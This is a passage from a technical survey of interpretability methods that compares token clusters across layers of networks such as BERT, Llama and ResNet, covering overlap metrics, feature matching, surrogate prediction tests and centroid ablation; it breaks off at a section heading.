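The card cluster has 40 members in layer 8 and 50 in layer 9, and 30 tokens belong to both. The Jaccard coefficient is therefore 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. Containment, the share of the old cluster that ends up in the new one, is 30/40 = 0.75, and 30/50 = 0.6 of the new cluster comes from the old one. If membership in the two layers were unrelated, the clusters would share 40 × 50 / 1,000 = 2 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

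Two BERT clusters of average size (210 tokens out of 210,000) would share only 0.21 tokens by chance. An overlap of 30 is far above that, but so is almost any overlap worth noticing.

The next step is to label each cluster. A simple rule uses majorities:

| Label | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | more than half of the old cluster goes to the new one, and more than half of the new one comes from the old | card terms |
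| Merged | two or more old clusters each send more than half of their members to the same new cluster, and none supplies more than half of it | surnames and first names |
| Split | two or more new clusters each get more than half of their members from the same old cluster, and none holds more than half of it | numbers |
| Gone | the old cluster's members scatter, and no new cluster draws mainly on it | words in "-ing" |
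| New | the members come from many old clusters, and no old cluster goes mainly to it | sentence openers |

The last two labels assume that the tokens listed under "other clusters" are spread over many clusters. Real data also contain mixed cases, such as a large cluster that continues while absorbing a small one, so it is best to report both shares with the label. A kept cluster can have only one partner, because only one cluster in the other layer can contain more than half of its tokens. A Jaccard value above 0.5 guarantees that each cluster shares more than half of its tokens with the other, but if both shares are barely above half, the value is only just above a third.

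Some researchers instead use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs clusters one to one so that the sum of the Jaccard values is as large as possible. Maximizing the sum can give an individual cluster a poor match. Suppose clusters A and B in the lower layer and C and D in the higher layer have 100 members each. A shares 55 members with C and 40 with D, while B shares 40 with C and none with D. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 0.38 + 0 = 0.38. Pairing A with D and B with C gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the algorithm returns the second pairing, even though most of A's members are in C.

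Matching clusters one layer at a time can hide how much they change overall. If a cluster keeps a random three-quarters of its members at each step, every step looks like a continuation, but only 32% of the original members remain after four layers. Comparing layer 8 directly with layer 12 avoids this error.

### Scores for whole partitions

The adjusted Rand index can compare two layers in the same way as two runs of one layer. Two other scores come from information theory and measure how far a token's cluster in one layer narrows down its cluster in the other. Let $p_i$ be the share of tokens in cluster $i$ of the lower layer's partition $U$, $q_j$ the share in cluster $j$ of the upper layer's partition $V$, and $r_{ij}$ the share in both. Then

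$$H(U) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad I(U;V) = \sum_{ij} r_{ij}\log_2\frac{r_{ij}}{p_i q_j}$$

The entropy $H(U)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about which cluster a random token belongs to, and $H(V)$ is the same for the upper layer. The mutual information $I$ is the part of this uncertainty that the other layer's partition removes. The variation of information (VI) adds up what remains, and the adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects $I$ for chance:

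$$\text{VI} = \big[H(U) - I\big] + \big[H(V) - I\big], \qquad \text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\frac{1}{2}\big[H(U)+H(V)\big] - E[I]}$$

Here $E[I]$ is the average mutual information of random partitions with the same cluster sizes. Identical partitions have an AMI of 1 and a VI of 0, and unrelated ones have an AMI of about 0. Other versions of AMI replace the average of the two entropies with their maximum or another mean, so a study should state which version it uses.

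VI has the advantage that its two parts measure different changes. The first grows when clusters merge, because a word's cluster in the upper layer no longer determines its cluster in the lower one, and the second grows when clusters split.

All these scores can mislead when the number of clusters changes, as it did between the two halves of Llama 3 8B. Suppose 9,000 questions form 60 equal clusters, which merge cleanly into 15. The ARI is only 0.38, even though all questions that shared a cluster still do.

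Unequal cluster sizes cause the opposite error. In a second hypothetical case, one cluster of 700 tokens stays intact, while the ten tokens in each of 30 smaller clusters end up in ten different clusters.

| Invented case | ARI | AMI | VI from merging | VI from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 equal clusters merge cleanly into 15 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 2.0 bits | 0 |
| One large cluster stays, 30 small ones dissolve | 0.99 | 0.51 | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |

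The ARI is almost perfect in the second case because the large cluster contains more than 99% of the pairs that share a cluster. A reader who relied on it to judge whether the cluster behind an explanation survived would be wrong for 30 of the 31 clusters.

VI has no correction for chance and tends to rise with the number of clusters. With plenty of tokens, two unrelated partitions into four equal clusters are about 4 bits apart, and two into 16 are about 8 bits apart. Using the same K in both layers makes the scores easier to compare, but it can hide a real merger. If two groups become one, the algorithm has to split something else to return K clusters.

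### Neighbours instead of clusters

Two nearly identical sets of vectors can produce different partitions, so some of the change between layers may come from the clustering algorithm. Neighbourhood overlap avoids this by comparing each item's nearest neighbours directly. For every item $i$, it finds the set $N_k^{\ell}(i)$ of the $k$ nearest items in layer $\ell$, finds the same for layer $m$, and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

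$$\chi^{\ell,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|N_k^{\ell}(i)\cap N_k^{m}(i)|}{k}$$

In a made-up example with $k = 4$, the neighbours of "trump" are "hearts", "ace", "bid" and "clubs" in one layer and "hearts", "ace", "beat" and "win" in the next. Two of the four neighbours are the same, so the overlap is 0.5.

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) applied this measure to ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. They used 90,000 images from 300 categories and set $k$ to 30, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.0003. The first layer changed most of the images' nearest neighbours, with an overlap of about 0.2. From there to layer 142, neighbouring layers had an overlap of about 0.95. The overlap then dropped to 0.55 in a single layer, and was 0.61 at layer 151, as images of the same category came together.

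Each layer had nearly the same neighbours as the one before, but up to layer 142 the neighbours had almost nothing in common with those in the output layer. In the middle of the network, it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of an image's neighbours. If 5% were permanently replaced at every layer, half would be gone after about 14 layers, so probably either some lost neighbours return later or some persist through more layers than others.

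The results hardly depended on $k$ over a wide range, although the late transition became hard to see at $k = 300$. A more serious problem is that a few items can be neighbours of nearly everything. Around layer 34, one image appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbourhoods, and the ten most frequent images appeared in almost half. These hubs were mostly simple patterns on plain backgrounds. When two layers have the same hubs, the overlap rises for most items, even if their other neighbours have changed.

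Other occurrences of the same word can inflate the overlap of word vectors in a similar way, so the neighbours should exclude them.

Neighbourhood overlap compares two layers at a time and can't tell whether a structure lasted through all the layers between them. Zigzag persistence, a method from topology, follows structures through the whole network. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, represented each prompt by the vector of its last token and then took these steps:

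1. In each layer, join every vector to its four nearest neighbours.
2. Fill in a triangle wherever three vectors are all joined to one another, and treat groups of four and five in the same way.
3. Between each pair of adjacent layers, insert an "intersection layer" that contains only the links and filled shapes present in both.
4. Follow the structures along this sequence and record the layer where each one appears (its birth) and the layer where it disappears (its death).

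The structures include connected groups, loops and higher-dimensional holes. A connected group is the closest of these to a cluster. It can continue even if some of its links change, and when two groups join, one is counted as having ended. Four prompts form a loop, for example, if each is linked to the next in a ring but none is linked across it. Loops were by far the most common structure, with tens of thousands per layer, and Gardinazzi and colleagues chose four neighbours because this gave the most structures. Their main results are therefore about loops, and only indirectly about whether clusters persist.

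They studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia with 32 layers and about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from film reviews, general text, mathematics and computer code. They identified four phases in all four models. Many short-lived loops form in the early layers, and the longest-lived ones form in the middle. Small adjustments follow, and the prompts rearrange strongly again in the last two or three layers.

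Gardinazzi and colleagues then removed blocks of five layers and tested the models on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Removing early layers brought accuracy close to guessing, while removing layers after the middle did much less harm. Removing the last layers caused another drop. The models could therefore do without high-persistence layers more easily than others, which suggests that persistence doesn't mark the most important computation. These layers were still useful, though, since removing layers with high persistence from Llama 3 lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 65% to 53%.

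### Matching features between layers

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have to match features in one layer to features in the next. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands. Each direction is a feature, which is active on the tokens whose vectors use it. A token belongs to only one cluster but can have several active features, so one property of the token can persist from one layer to the next while another changes.

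Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used 10 million tokens to compare every feature in GPT-2 small with every feature in the next layer. Each layer has 24,576 features. They used four measures, three of which appear in the card example. Those three are the Jaccard coefficient, "sufficiency" (the share of the lower feature's tokens on which the upper feature is active, 0.75 in the example) and "necessity" (the share of the upper feature's tokens on which the lower feature is active, 0.6). The fourth is the ordinary correlation between the strengths of the two features.

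They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. One feature related to panic persisted from layer 0 to layer 5, and they think the residual stream probably carries such features. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

Such high turnover seems odd in a network that carries so much forward. The strict threshold partly explains it, and training the dictionaries separately may also contribute. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that even two SAEs trained on the same vectors can learn different features. A fair comparison would require first training two SAEs on one layer and counting the features they share. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's vectors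 that its SAE failed to reconstruct, but found no sign of them. They suggest that these features may have split or merged.

Some new features were combinations of old ones. A feature for Estonia in layer 2 was active almost only when two particular features in layer 1 were active, one of them for places in the Baltic region. A table based on finding one main ancestor for each feature would label such a feature new. Verbal descriptions are also unreliable for matching features. Two features with a correlation of 0.976 had quite different automatic labels, "proper nouns of people's names" and the name "Don".

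Other methods match features by their directions, which requires no text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired the features of different layers in Google's Gemma 2 one to one so that the total difference between their directions was as small as possible, after adjusting for the growth in vector length from layer to layer. A language model compared the descriptions of matched features and judged almost none to have the same meaning in the first layers, but the share rose after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches mainly to differences in how many features the early SAEs use at once. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) compares directions by cosine similarity and lets several features match the same one. This assumes that the vectors of the two layers have the same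 structure, which may not hold if a layer rotates them.

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar directions reveal which features affect one another. They studied the step from layer 7 to layer 8 in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each candidate consisted of one feature in the incoming residual stream, one in the feed-forward update and one in the outgoing stream. They removed the update feature and counted the effect as strong if the outgoing feature changed by at least two of its own standard deviations.

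This gave 38,125 strong cases. In 88.0% of them, the cosine between the outgoing feature's direction and each of the other two was below 0.7, so matching at that threshold would have missed them. Matching at 0.4 would have missed 62.1%. In Gemma-3-4B, where only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates were tested, the share below 0.7 was 53.6%. Many of the cases in either model may involve the same features, so they can't be counted as independent evidence. The results are preliminary and cover a single step in each model, but they suggest that a method designed to find copies will miss much of what a layer computes.

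### Why high persistence is weak evidence

A layer can change every output of a model without disturbing a single cluster. Suppose that it multiplies all vectors by the same positive number $a$, rotates them all in the same way (a rotation $Q$) and adds the same vector $b$ to each. For any two tokens,

$$\lVert (aQx + b) - (aQy + b) \rVert = a\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

The shift and the rotation leave all distances unchanged, and the scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor. Every merge cost under Ward's rule is therefore multiplied by $a^2$, and the merges happen in the same order. K-means also returns the same partition if it starts from the same tokens.

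The part of the model that uses the vectors may respond to them quite differently. In this invented example, a classifier labels a film review positive when the vector's first number is above zero, and its confidence depends on how far that number is from zero.

| What the layer does to every vector | "tedious" | "charming" | Clusters | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | | negative and positive, 88% confidence |
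| Adds (5, 0) | (3, 0) | (7, 0) | unchanged | both positive |
| Rotates by 180 degrees | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | unchanged | reversed |
| Doubles | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | unchanged | as at first, but 98% confidence |

The ARI, AMI and neighbourhood overlap would all be 1 in every row, VI would be 0, and the zigzag method would record no births or deaths. Rotation and uniform scaling also leave cosine-based clusters unchanged, but a shift can change them.

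Real layers give each token its own update, but the residual stream still limits how much the distances can change. If no update is longer than 1, no distance between two tokens can change by more than 2. If the members of each cluster start within 3 of one another and different clusters start at least 10 apart, then after the layer the members are still within 5 of one another and the clusters at least 8 apart. Single, complete and average linkage will therefore all recover the same clusters. This holds for every update of that size, including one that determines the model's output because a later layer multiplies it by large weights.

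Csordás and colleagues found relatively small updates in much of the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. This may not hold for BERT, because it rescales every vector separately after adding each update.

A change in the clusters from one layer to the next is more informative, but only if it is larger than the change between repeated runs on one layer. If clusterings of two halves of the data from layer 8 have an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of only 0.6, then an ARI of 0.6 between layers 8 and 9 is not evidence that the clusters reorganised.

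### Baselines for persistence

Word identity is probably the most important baseline. If every word has its own cluster in both layers, persistence is perfect, even though the clusters contain no information about context. Occurrences of the same word also tend to fall in the same cluster. Suppose 1,000 tokens consist of 50 words with 20 occurrences each. One cluster contains every occurrence of two words, and an unrelated cluster in the other layer contains every occurrence of three. Their expected overlap by chance is 2.4 tokens, but they have a 12% chance of sharing at least one word, and therefore at least 20 tokens. A test that treats tokens as independent would give such an overlap a probability near zero.

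Shuffling can measure this effect. One version swaps whole words between clusters, keeping each word's occurrences together, to show how much overlap a few shared words can produce. A second version shuffles cluster labels only among occurrences of the same word. For example, if 12 of the 20 occurrences of "trump" are in a card cluster and eight are in a name cluster, the shuffle keeps those counts but randomizes which occurrences are in which cluster. If the real overlap is clearly higher than the shuffled overlap, the layers separate the word's senses in similar ways, so part of the persistence depends on context. Shuffling labels across all tokens is also useful for Jaccard and containment, which don't correct for chance, but it only rules out the weakest explanation, that the overlap is random.

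The starting vectors are a useful baseline here too, because we learn little from a cluster persisting from layer 8 to layer 9 if it is already present at layer 0. Researchers should also report overlap between distant layers, since agreement can be 95% at each step but almost zero across the whole network, as in ResNet152.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture separates the effect of the architecture from that of learning. The untrained network has a residual stream but has learned nothing from text, so any persistence of clusters across its layers comes from the architecture, the random weights and the input. The untrained vectors must be spread out, because if they are all nearly identical, their nearest neighbours depend on tiny rounding errors.

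### Token clusters in trained and untrained transformers

*Part 1*, the first in a series of 2026 posts on the forum LessWrong, includes such a comparison. The series tests a mathematical theory of attention which predicts that, in a simplified transformer, the tokens of a text first gather into several groups and eventually collapse into one point. The experiments used trained GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT models, and versions of GPT-2 Large and ALBERT with random weights. The inputs were eight texts of about 23 to 512 tokens, including encyclopedia prose, French fiction and computer code, plus a control made of repeated full stops.

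Each cluster here groups tokens within one text, whereas the BERT studies grouped words from thousands of sentences. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions using cosine distance and can leave tokens without a cluster. The Hungarian algorithm then matches clusters between adjacent layers by their Jaccard values, and matches below 0.1 are discarded.

Running trained ALBERT-base for 48 layers on a Wikipedia paragraph produced about 287 chains of matched clusters. The chains lasted about five layers on average and 27 at most, and there were roughly 57 mergers. The post also reports the share of tokens that kept the same nearest neighbour from one layer to the next, which is neighbourhood overlap with $k = 1$. This share stayed steady in the same layers as the overall pattern of similarities.

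The untrained networks clustered tokens more strongly than the trained ones. In untrained ALBERT, practically all pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by about the third layer, whatever the text. In GPT-2 Large, about 75% of pairs reached that level with random weights, compared with 1% to 16% after training. Untrained ALBERT briefly formed many small groups, which then merged into one, while the trained version formed several lasting groups. *Part 1* concludes that the architecture pulls tokens together by default, and that training counteracts this and keeps several groups apart.

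This is a useful warning against treating clusters as a sign of learning, but the figures for persistence are less reliable. A Jaccard threshold of 0.1 is very permissive. Two clusters of 100 tokens match if they share 19. A cluster of two tokens, the smallest size allowed, still counts as continuing if one token is replaced, because the Jaccard value is then a third. Some of the longer chains may therefore have replaced most of their members along the way.

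The chain counts probably also include groups found among nearly identical vectors. ALBERT-base normally has 12 layers, so three-quarters of the 48-layer run is beyond its trained depth, and its token vectors collapse, becoming nearly identical, by about layer 24. The post excludes collapsed layers from its similarity and nearest-neighbour scores but does not mention excluding them from the chains.

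The method for finding stable stretches of layers has a related flaw, which the post acknowledges. It looks for layers where the share of pairs above 0.9 stays constant, and a collapsed network also meets this condition. By this test, untrained ALBERT appeared to confirm the theory's prediction of long-lasting groups, but only because it collapsed early and stayed collapsed. A better test would compare how long clusters last in trained and untrained models with the same number of layers, stop before either collapses, and match only clusters that share a majority of their members.

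## Predicting the model's output from cluster membership

The measures so far compare clusters with other clusters. To connect clusters with the model's behaviour, a researcher can test whether knowing an input's cluster helps predict the model's output. The predictor may be a person or a surrogate, a small program trained to imitate the model from the clusters alone. A cluster that doesn't improve prediction at all probably explains little about the output. Better prediction doesn't prove that the cluster explains the output, though, because many things that predict a model's output play no part in producing it.

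### How to set up the test

Mayne and colleagues devised a test for written explanations that compares how an observer guesses a model's answers to related inputs with and without the explanation. They turned tables of data into short texts, such as descriptions of heart patients, and paired each case with another real one that differed in at most two features, such as age. The observers were five language models, which saw both cases and the explained model's answer to the first.

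The observers know the first answer both times, so an explanation that only repeats it doesn't improve their guesses. The gains reported earlier correspond to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy over 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations that a different model wrote for the same answer helped less, so part of the gain came from information specific to the model under test. Although the explanations helped on average, 5% to 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong guess.

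The second case must be neither too similar to the first nor too different from it. If only one feature ever changes, the test can't show how features interact. If the cases differ too much, the observer has to know what else the model has learned, which the explanation could not have covered.

Tests of clusters have used a simpler design, in which the predictor guesses the output for the same input that produced the cluster. A cluster that only repeats the output therefore gets a perfect score.

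### A surrogate built on cluster paths

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) tested such a surrogate on image classifiers, so each vector represents a whole image instead of a word. They ran k-means separately at several layers, skipping the earliest ones, which mostly detect simple visual features. They then assigned each image to the nearest centroid at each layer. The resulting sequence of cluster numbers, such as 0→2→1, is the image's path.

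The surrogate is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. It receives the path as a row of zeros and ones with one position per cluster. With three clusters at each of three layers, 0→2→1 becomes 1,0,0 for the first layer, 0,0,1 for the second and 0,1,0 for the third. Its score, often called fidelity, is the share of images for which the surrogate $g$ gives the same answer as the network $f$:

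$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(\text{path}(x_i)) = f(x_i)\,\big]$$

The main test used a network that labels celebrities in photographs as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered 10,000 training images at four layers, with five clusters at each of the first three.

| What the surrogate receives | Agreement with the network |
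|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| First three layers only | 78% |
| Whole path, 5 clusters in the final layer | 81% |
| Whole path, 10 clusters in the final layer | 88% |
| Whole path, 15 clusters in the final layer | about 90% |

The final layer in this table consists of the network's five output scores, one for each hair type. The network's answer is the type with the highest score, so the raw scores always determine the answer. The 71% therefore reflects how much information is lost when five clusters replace the scores, and the rise to 90% mostly reflects finer clusters. The 78% is more interesting because it comes from layers before the output and from at most 125 paths.

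Even 90% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the network classified 90.08% of its training images correctly. A predictor that knew each person's true hair type, and nothing about the network, would also agree with the network about 90% of the time. A surrogate could reach the same score by learning which paths contain blond people. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the method as showing statistical correlation, without the causal guarantees of studies that trace individual components.

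More clusters also make the paths harder for people to use. The number of possible paths is the product of the cluster counts at each layer. A larger image model with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters at four layers had 800,000 possible paths. Only 28,712 of these occurred, but the 1,000 most common covered only 47% of the images.

### The coloured patches

In another experiment, Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether the paths would reveal a cue they had planted. They added a red patch to most cat pictures and a blue patch to most dog pictures, then trained a small network to tell cats from dogs. The patch's color matched the animal 90% of the time. They then clustered 10,000 images at four layers, and nearly all of the images followed one of three paths.

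| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

The paths clearly follow colour, and they again show the effect of K, the number of clusters. The first three layers had only two clusters each, so images with mixed colours shared the red images' clusters until the final layer, which had three.

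When Kroeger and Bindschaedler made the patch colours random, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, close to guessing. Path purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their path, fell from 0.96 to 0.54. The images were still grouped by colour, and more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of red-patch images also had red patches, but the colour groups no longer matched the animals.

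The experiment is good evidence that paths can reveal a dominant cue. However, the evidence that the network uses the cue is the drop in accuracy, which can be measured without clusters. A useful control would be a second network trained with random patch colours from the start, so that colour would not help with the task. If its paths also split by colour, such a split would not be evidence that a network uses colour.

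The same figures also show that a prediction test can be badly misleading. Accuracy is the agreement between the true label and the network's answer, so an observer who believed that the network recognises animals would have predicted its answers on the original test images 96.5% of the time. That explanation would have had excellent fidelity but been wrong, because the network was relying almost entirely on the patches. Only images that separated the animal from the patch exposed the error.

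Some interpretations of the hair network have this weakness. One path for grey hair contains men in formal suits, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that clothing and hair shade very likely influenced the network's decision. But men with grey hair may wear suits more often in celebrity photographs. Clothing would then appear in the path and help predict the answer even if the network did not use it. Editing the clothes while leaving the hair unchanged would show whether clothing affects the network's output.

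### Paths that change when the answer does not

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measured how much the paths change when the image is altered slightly. Path agreement is the share of layers at which the altered image stays in the same cluster as the original, averaged over images. They compared it with the network's accuracy. Accuracy here seems to mean matching the network's prediction for the unaltered image, because it is 100% when nothing changes, while the network classifies only 86% of validation images correctly.

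| Change to the image | Path agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation up to 0.1 | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.25 | 90% | 93% |
| Shift of up to 5% of the image size | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| The same shift, with rotation and rescaling | 77.4% | 90.4% |

With four layers, a path agreement of 90% means that an average of 0.4 clusters changed per image, so between 10% and 40% of the images got a different path. Only about 7% got a different answer.

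Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that the network's internal processing is drifting before its answers go wrong. But an image near the boundary between two clusters may instead change its path after a tiny movement that makes no difference to the network, which would count against the method under Jacovi and Goldberg's Prediction Assumption. One could test which reading is right by checking whether images whose path changes under weak noise are more likely than others to get a wrong answer under stronger noise.

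The paths do work well for detecting unfamiliar images, though a detector can be useful without explaining anything. In a variant that clusters six summary statistics of each layer, images from outside the training data tended to have rare paths. Across three datasets, this variant ranked a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one about 97% of the time.

### Two studies with human readers

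For language models, the evidence on prediction comes from people who could already see the model's output and did not have to predict it. In the LACOAT study, Yu and colleagues asked four annotators whether the cluster helped them understand why the model had made "that prediction". A majority found the cluster helpful for 27 of the 28 correct predictions and 17 of the 22 incorrect ones, so readers could often make sense of a mistake too. (The appendix gives the number of samples as 100 instead of 50.)

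A second study by Yu and colleagues has the same limitation. Four annotators rated three explanations of each of 100 predictions: LACOAT's, the words highlighted by integrated gradients, and those of Cockatiel, another concept-based method. In the combined ratings, LACOAT did at least as well as both alternatives in 89% of cases. That figure includes ties, and the annotators saw LACOAT's clusters from three layers but the other methods' explanations from only one layer each.

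Garg and colleagues tested prediction directly by showing 14 annotators word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews and asking whether the model had judged each sentence positive or negative. The annotators did not see the sentence, the model's answer or the correct answer. The researchers compared LACOAT's clusters with those of the cross-layer codebook, which learns prototypes in one layer that help reconstruct the vectors of a higher one.

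| | LACOAT's clusters | Cross-layer codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model's label | 54.1% | 78.2% |
| Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

The choice of sentences makes this test stricter than the one for cluster paths. Garg and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect positive and negative predictions, so the model was wrong about half the time. An annotator who knew every sentence's true sentiment would have matched the model in only about 50% of cases, the same as by guessing at random. The codebook's 78% is well above that baseline, while LACOAT's 54% is barely different from it.

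LACOAT's clusters were plausible enough for the annotators to read a sentiment into them, and the kappa values show moderate agreement on which sentiment, but their shared impression had almost no relation to the model's answer. With the codebook, agreement was so high that the wrong guesses must be concentrated in a few sentences. If everyone had agreed on every sentence, 78% accuracy would correspond to 15 sentences that all 14 people guessed right and four on which the word cloud misled them all.

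This also means that the 266 guesses per method carry much less information than 266 independent guesses would. If we treat the codebook's result as 15 successes in 19 independent sentences, it is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. For LACOAT's clusters, ten successes in 19 gives about 30% to 75%. The codebook is probably better on this task, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

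Part of the advantage may come from how the codebook is trained. In BERT and RoBERTa, Garg and colleagues train it to reconstruct layer 12 from layer 8, whereas the clusters are built from layer 8 alone. In a fine-tuned classifier, layer 12 contains a lot of information about the label, so the prototypes can sort words by the label of the whole review. For example, "entertainment" belonged to one prototype in a negative review and to another in a positive one, and more than 90% of the words assigned to each prototype came from reviews with the matching label.

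A codebook trained on a single layer would separate the two effects, but the human study did not include one. Another comparison did, using language models to rate explanations from 1 to 3. LACOAT's clusters averaged 1.68, the single-layer codebook 1.82 and the cross-layer codebook 1.89, so most of the gain over LACOAT did not require a second layer. However, the language models were given the prediction, so their ratings measure plausibility.

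### Why scores rise towards the output

How well a cluster predicts the output depends heavily on its layer. Yu and colleagues counted how many of the 400 clusters in their RoBERTa sentiment model drew at least 90% of their members from reviews with the same label. There were 45 such clusters in the starting vectors, 141 in layer 8 and 380 in layer 12.

Last-layer clusters mostly repeat the model's prediction, so a surrogate given only the most important token's cluster from layer 12 would have almost perfect fidelity without explaining the prediction. Researchers can nearly always raise fidelity by using a layer closer to the output, so fidelity scores are comparable only between methods applied to the same layer.

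The label counts also understate how well clusters in the lower layers could predict the model's output. Yu and colleagues treat a cluster with 80% negative members as mixed, but a surrogate model would use it to predict "negative" and would often be right. Training a surrogate at each layer would show where the output becomes predictable, which is more useful than a single high score at the final layer.

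### When a cluster's meaning depends on the dataset

A surrogate may also work only on the kind of text that produced the clusters. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) recounts a similar problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021, when they tried to work out what single neurons in BERT represent by looking at sentences from a dataset. A neuron that seemed to stand for one concept in one dataset seemed to stand for a completely unrelated concept in another. They called this an interpretability illusion and attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common text collections.

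Using varied text helps to some extent. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may not be subject to the illusion, because each is tied to predicting a particular token and because the examples come from at least two parts of The Pile, a large collection of different datasets. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text, such as ordinary prose.

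Clusters are open to the same error. A cluster lists the words from one set of texts that fall in a region of the vector space, and other texts could put quite different words there. Suppose a cluster from film reviews contains "tedious", "dull" and "plodding". In medical notes, the same region might hold "chronic", "persistent" and "recurrent", so the model may have grouped the words by long duration and not by disapproval. Either description fits the reviews and would help an observer predict the verdict on a film.

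Repeating the clustering on new samples of film reviews wouldn't reveal this, because every sample would have the same gap, so the stability tests described earlier wouldn't detect it either. A better check is to assign words from a second kind of text to the existing clusters and have annotators label the old and new members separately, without knowing that both sets come from the same cluster. Dalvi and colleagues built their clusters entirely from news, so their labels would need this check before anyone applied them to other text. Clusters from film reviews are adequate for a classifier that only handles film reviews.

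### Baselines for a prediction test

The minimum baseline is the better of two simple predictors, one that always guesses the model's most common answer and one that always gives the correct answer. The second is hard to beat overall when the model is accurate. For example, if a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, the second predictor matches the model's output on those 900 and fails on the other 100. Results on the model's mistakes should therefore appear separately.

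| Predictor | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Clusters | 830 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 90% |

The clusters and the correct answer have identical overall scores, but the clusters predict most of the model's mistakes and the correct answer predicts none, so the clusters must hold information about this particular model. Garg and colleagues use a balanced sample for the same purpose.

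A stricter baseline uses the same number of clusters from a model that has not been trained on the task, such as BERT before fine-tuning. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with explanations by other models follows the same logic. If the original BERT's clusters predict the classifier's answers just as well, the clusters describe the reviews rather than anything specific to the classifier. The comparison should therefore focus on the difference between the two scores, and the surrogate should use the same layer and training data in both cases.

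Finally, the observer should be given the model's answer to one input and asked to predict its answers to related inputs. In the review "A tedious film with fine costumes", a researcher could replace "tedious" with "plodding" from the same cluster, or with an equally negative word from a different one. If the cluster captures what affects the model's output, the word from the same cluster should change the model's confidence less than the word from the other. An observer who knows the cluster should then predict the new outputs better than one who knows only that the word was negative.

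## Removing a cluster and watching the prediction

A cluster can predict a model's output without contributing to it. An ablation tests whether the model uses the cluster by removing the cluster's centroid from the model's internal state and checking whether the output changes. Tests of LACOAT, VQLC and the cross-layer codebook have all found large changes in some models, but it is much less clear that the cluster named in the explanation caused them.

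### Two ways to remove a cluster

Let $z$ be the vector that the researcher alters and $v$ the centroid of the cluster. Subtraction takes the centroid away once:

$$z_{\text{sub}} = z - v$$

Projection measures how much of $v$ the vector contains and takes away that amount:

$$z_{\text{proj}} = z - \frac{z\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

The dot product $z\cdot v$ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. If the fraction equals 1, the two methods agree. Otherwise they can lead to different conclusions, as in this invented example. The classifier labels a review negative if the vector's first number is below zero and positive if it is above zero, and the centroid is (−4, 0).

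| Vector $z$ | Fraction | After subtraction | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−6, 2) | 1.5 | (−2, 2), still negative | (0, 2), undecided |
| (−2, 2) | 0.5 | (2, 2), now positive | (0, 2), undecided |
| (−4.2, 0.3) | 1.05 | (−0.2, 0.3), barely negative | (0, 0.3), undecided |

Subtraction removes too little from the vector in the top row and too much from the one below it, which ends up positive although the review contained nothing positive. Projection leaves no component along the centroid in either case. Garg and colleagues chose projection over LACOAT's subtraction because they consider it more targeted. But the choice makes little difference when $z$ lies close to $v$, as in the bottom row, because both methods then remove almost the whole vector.

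### What subtraction did to RoBERTa

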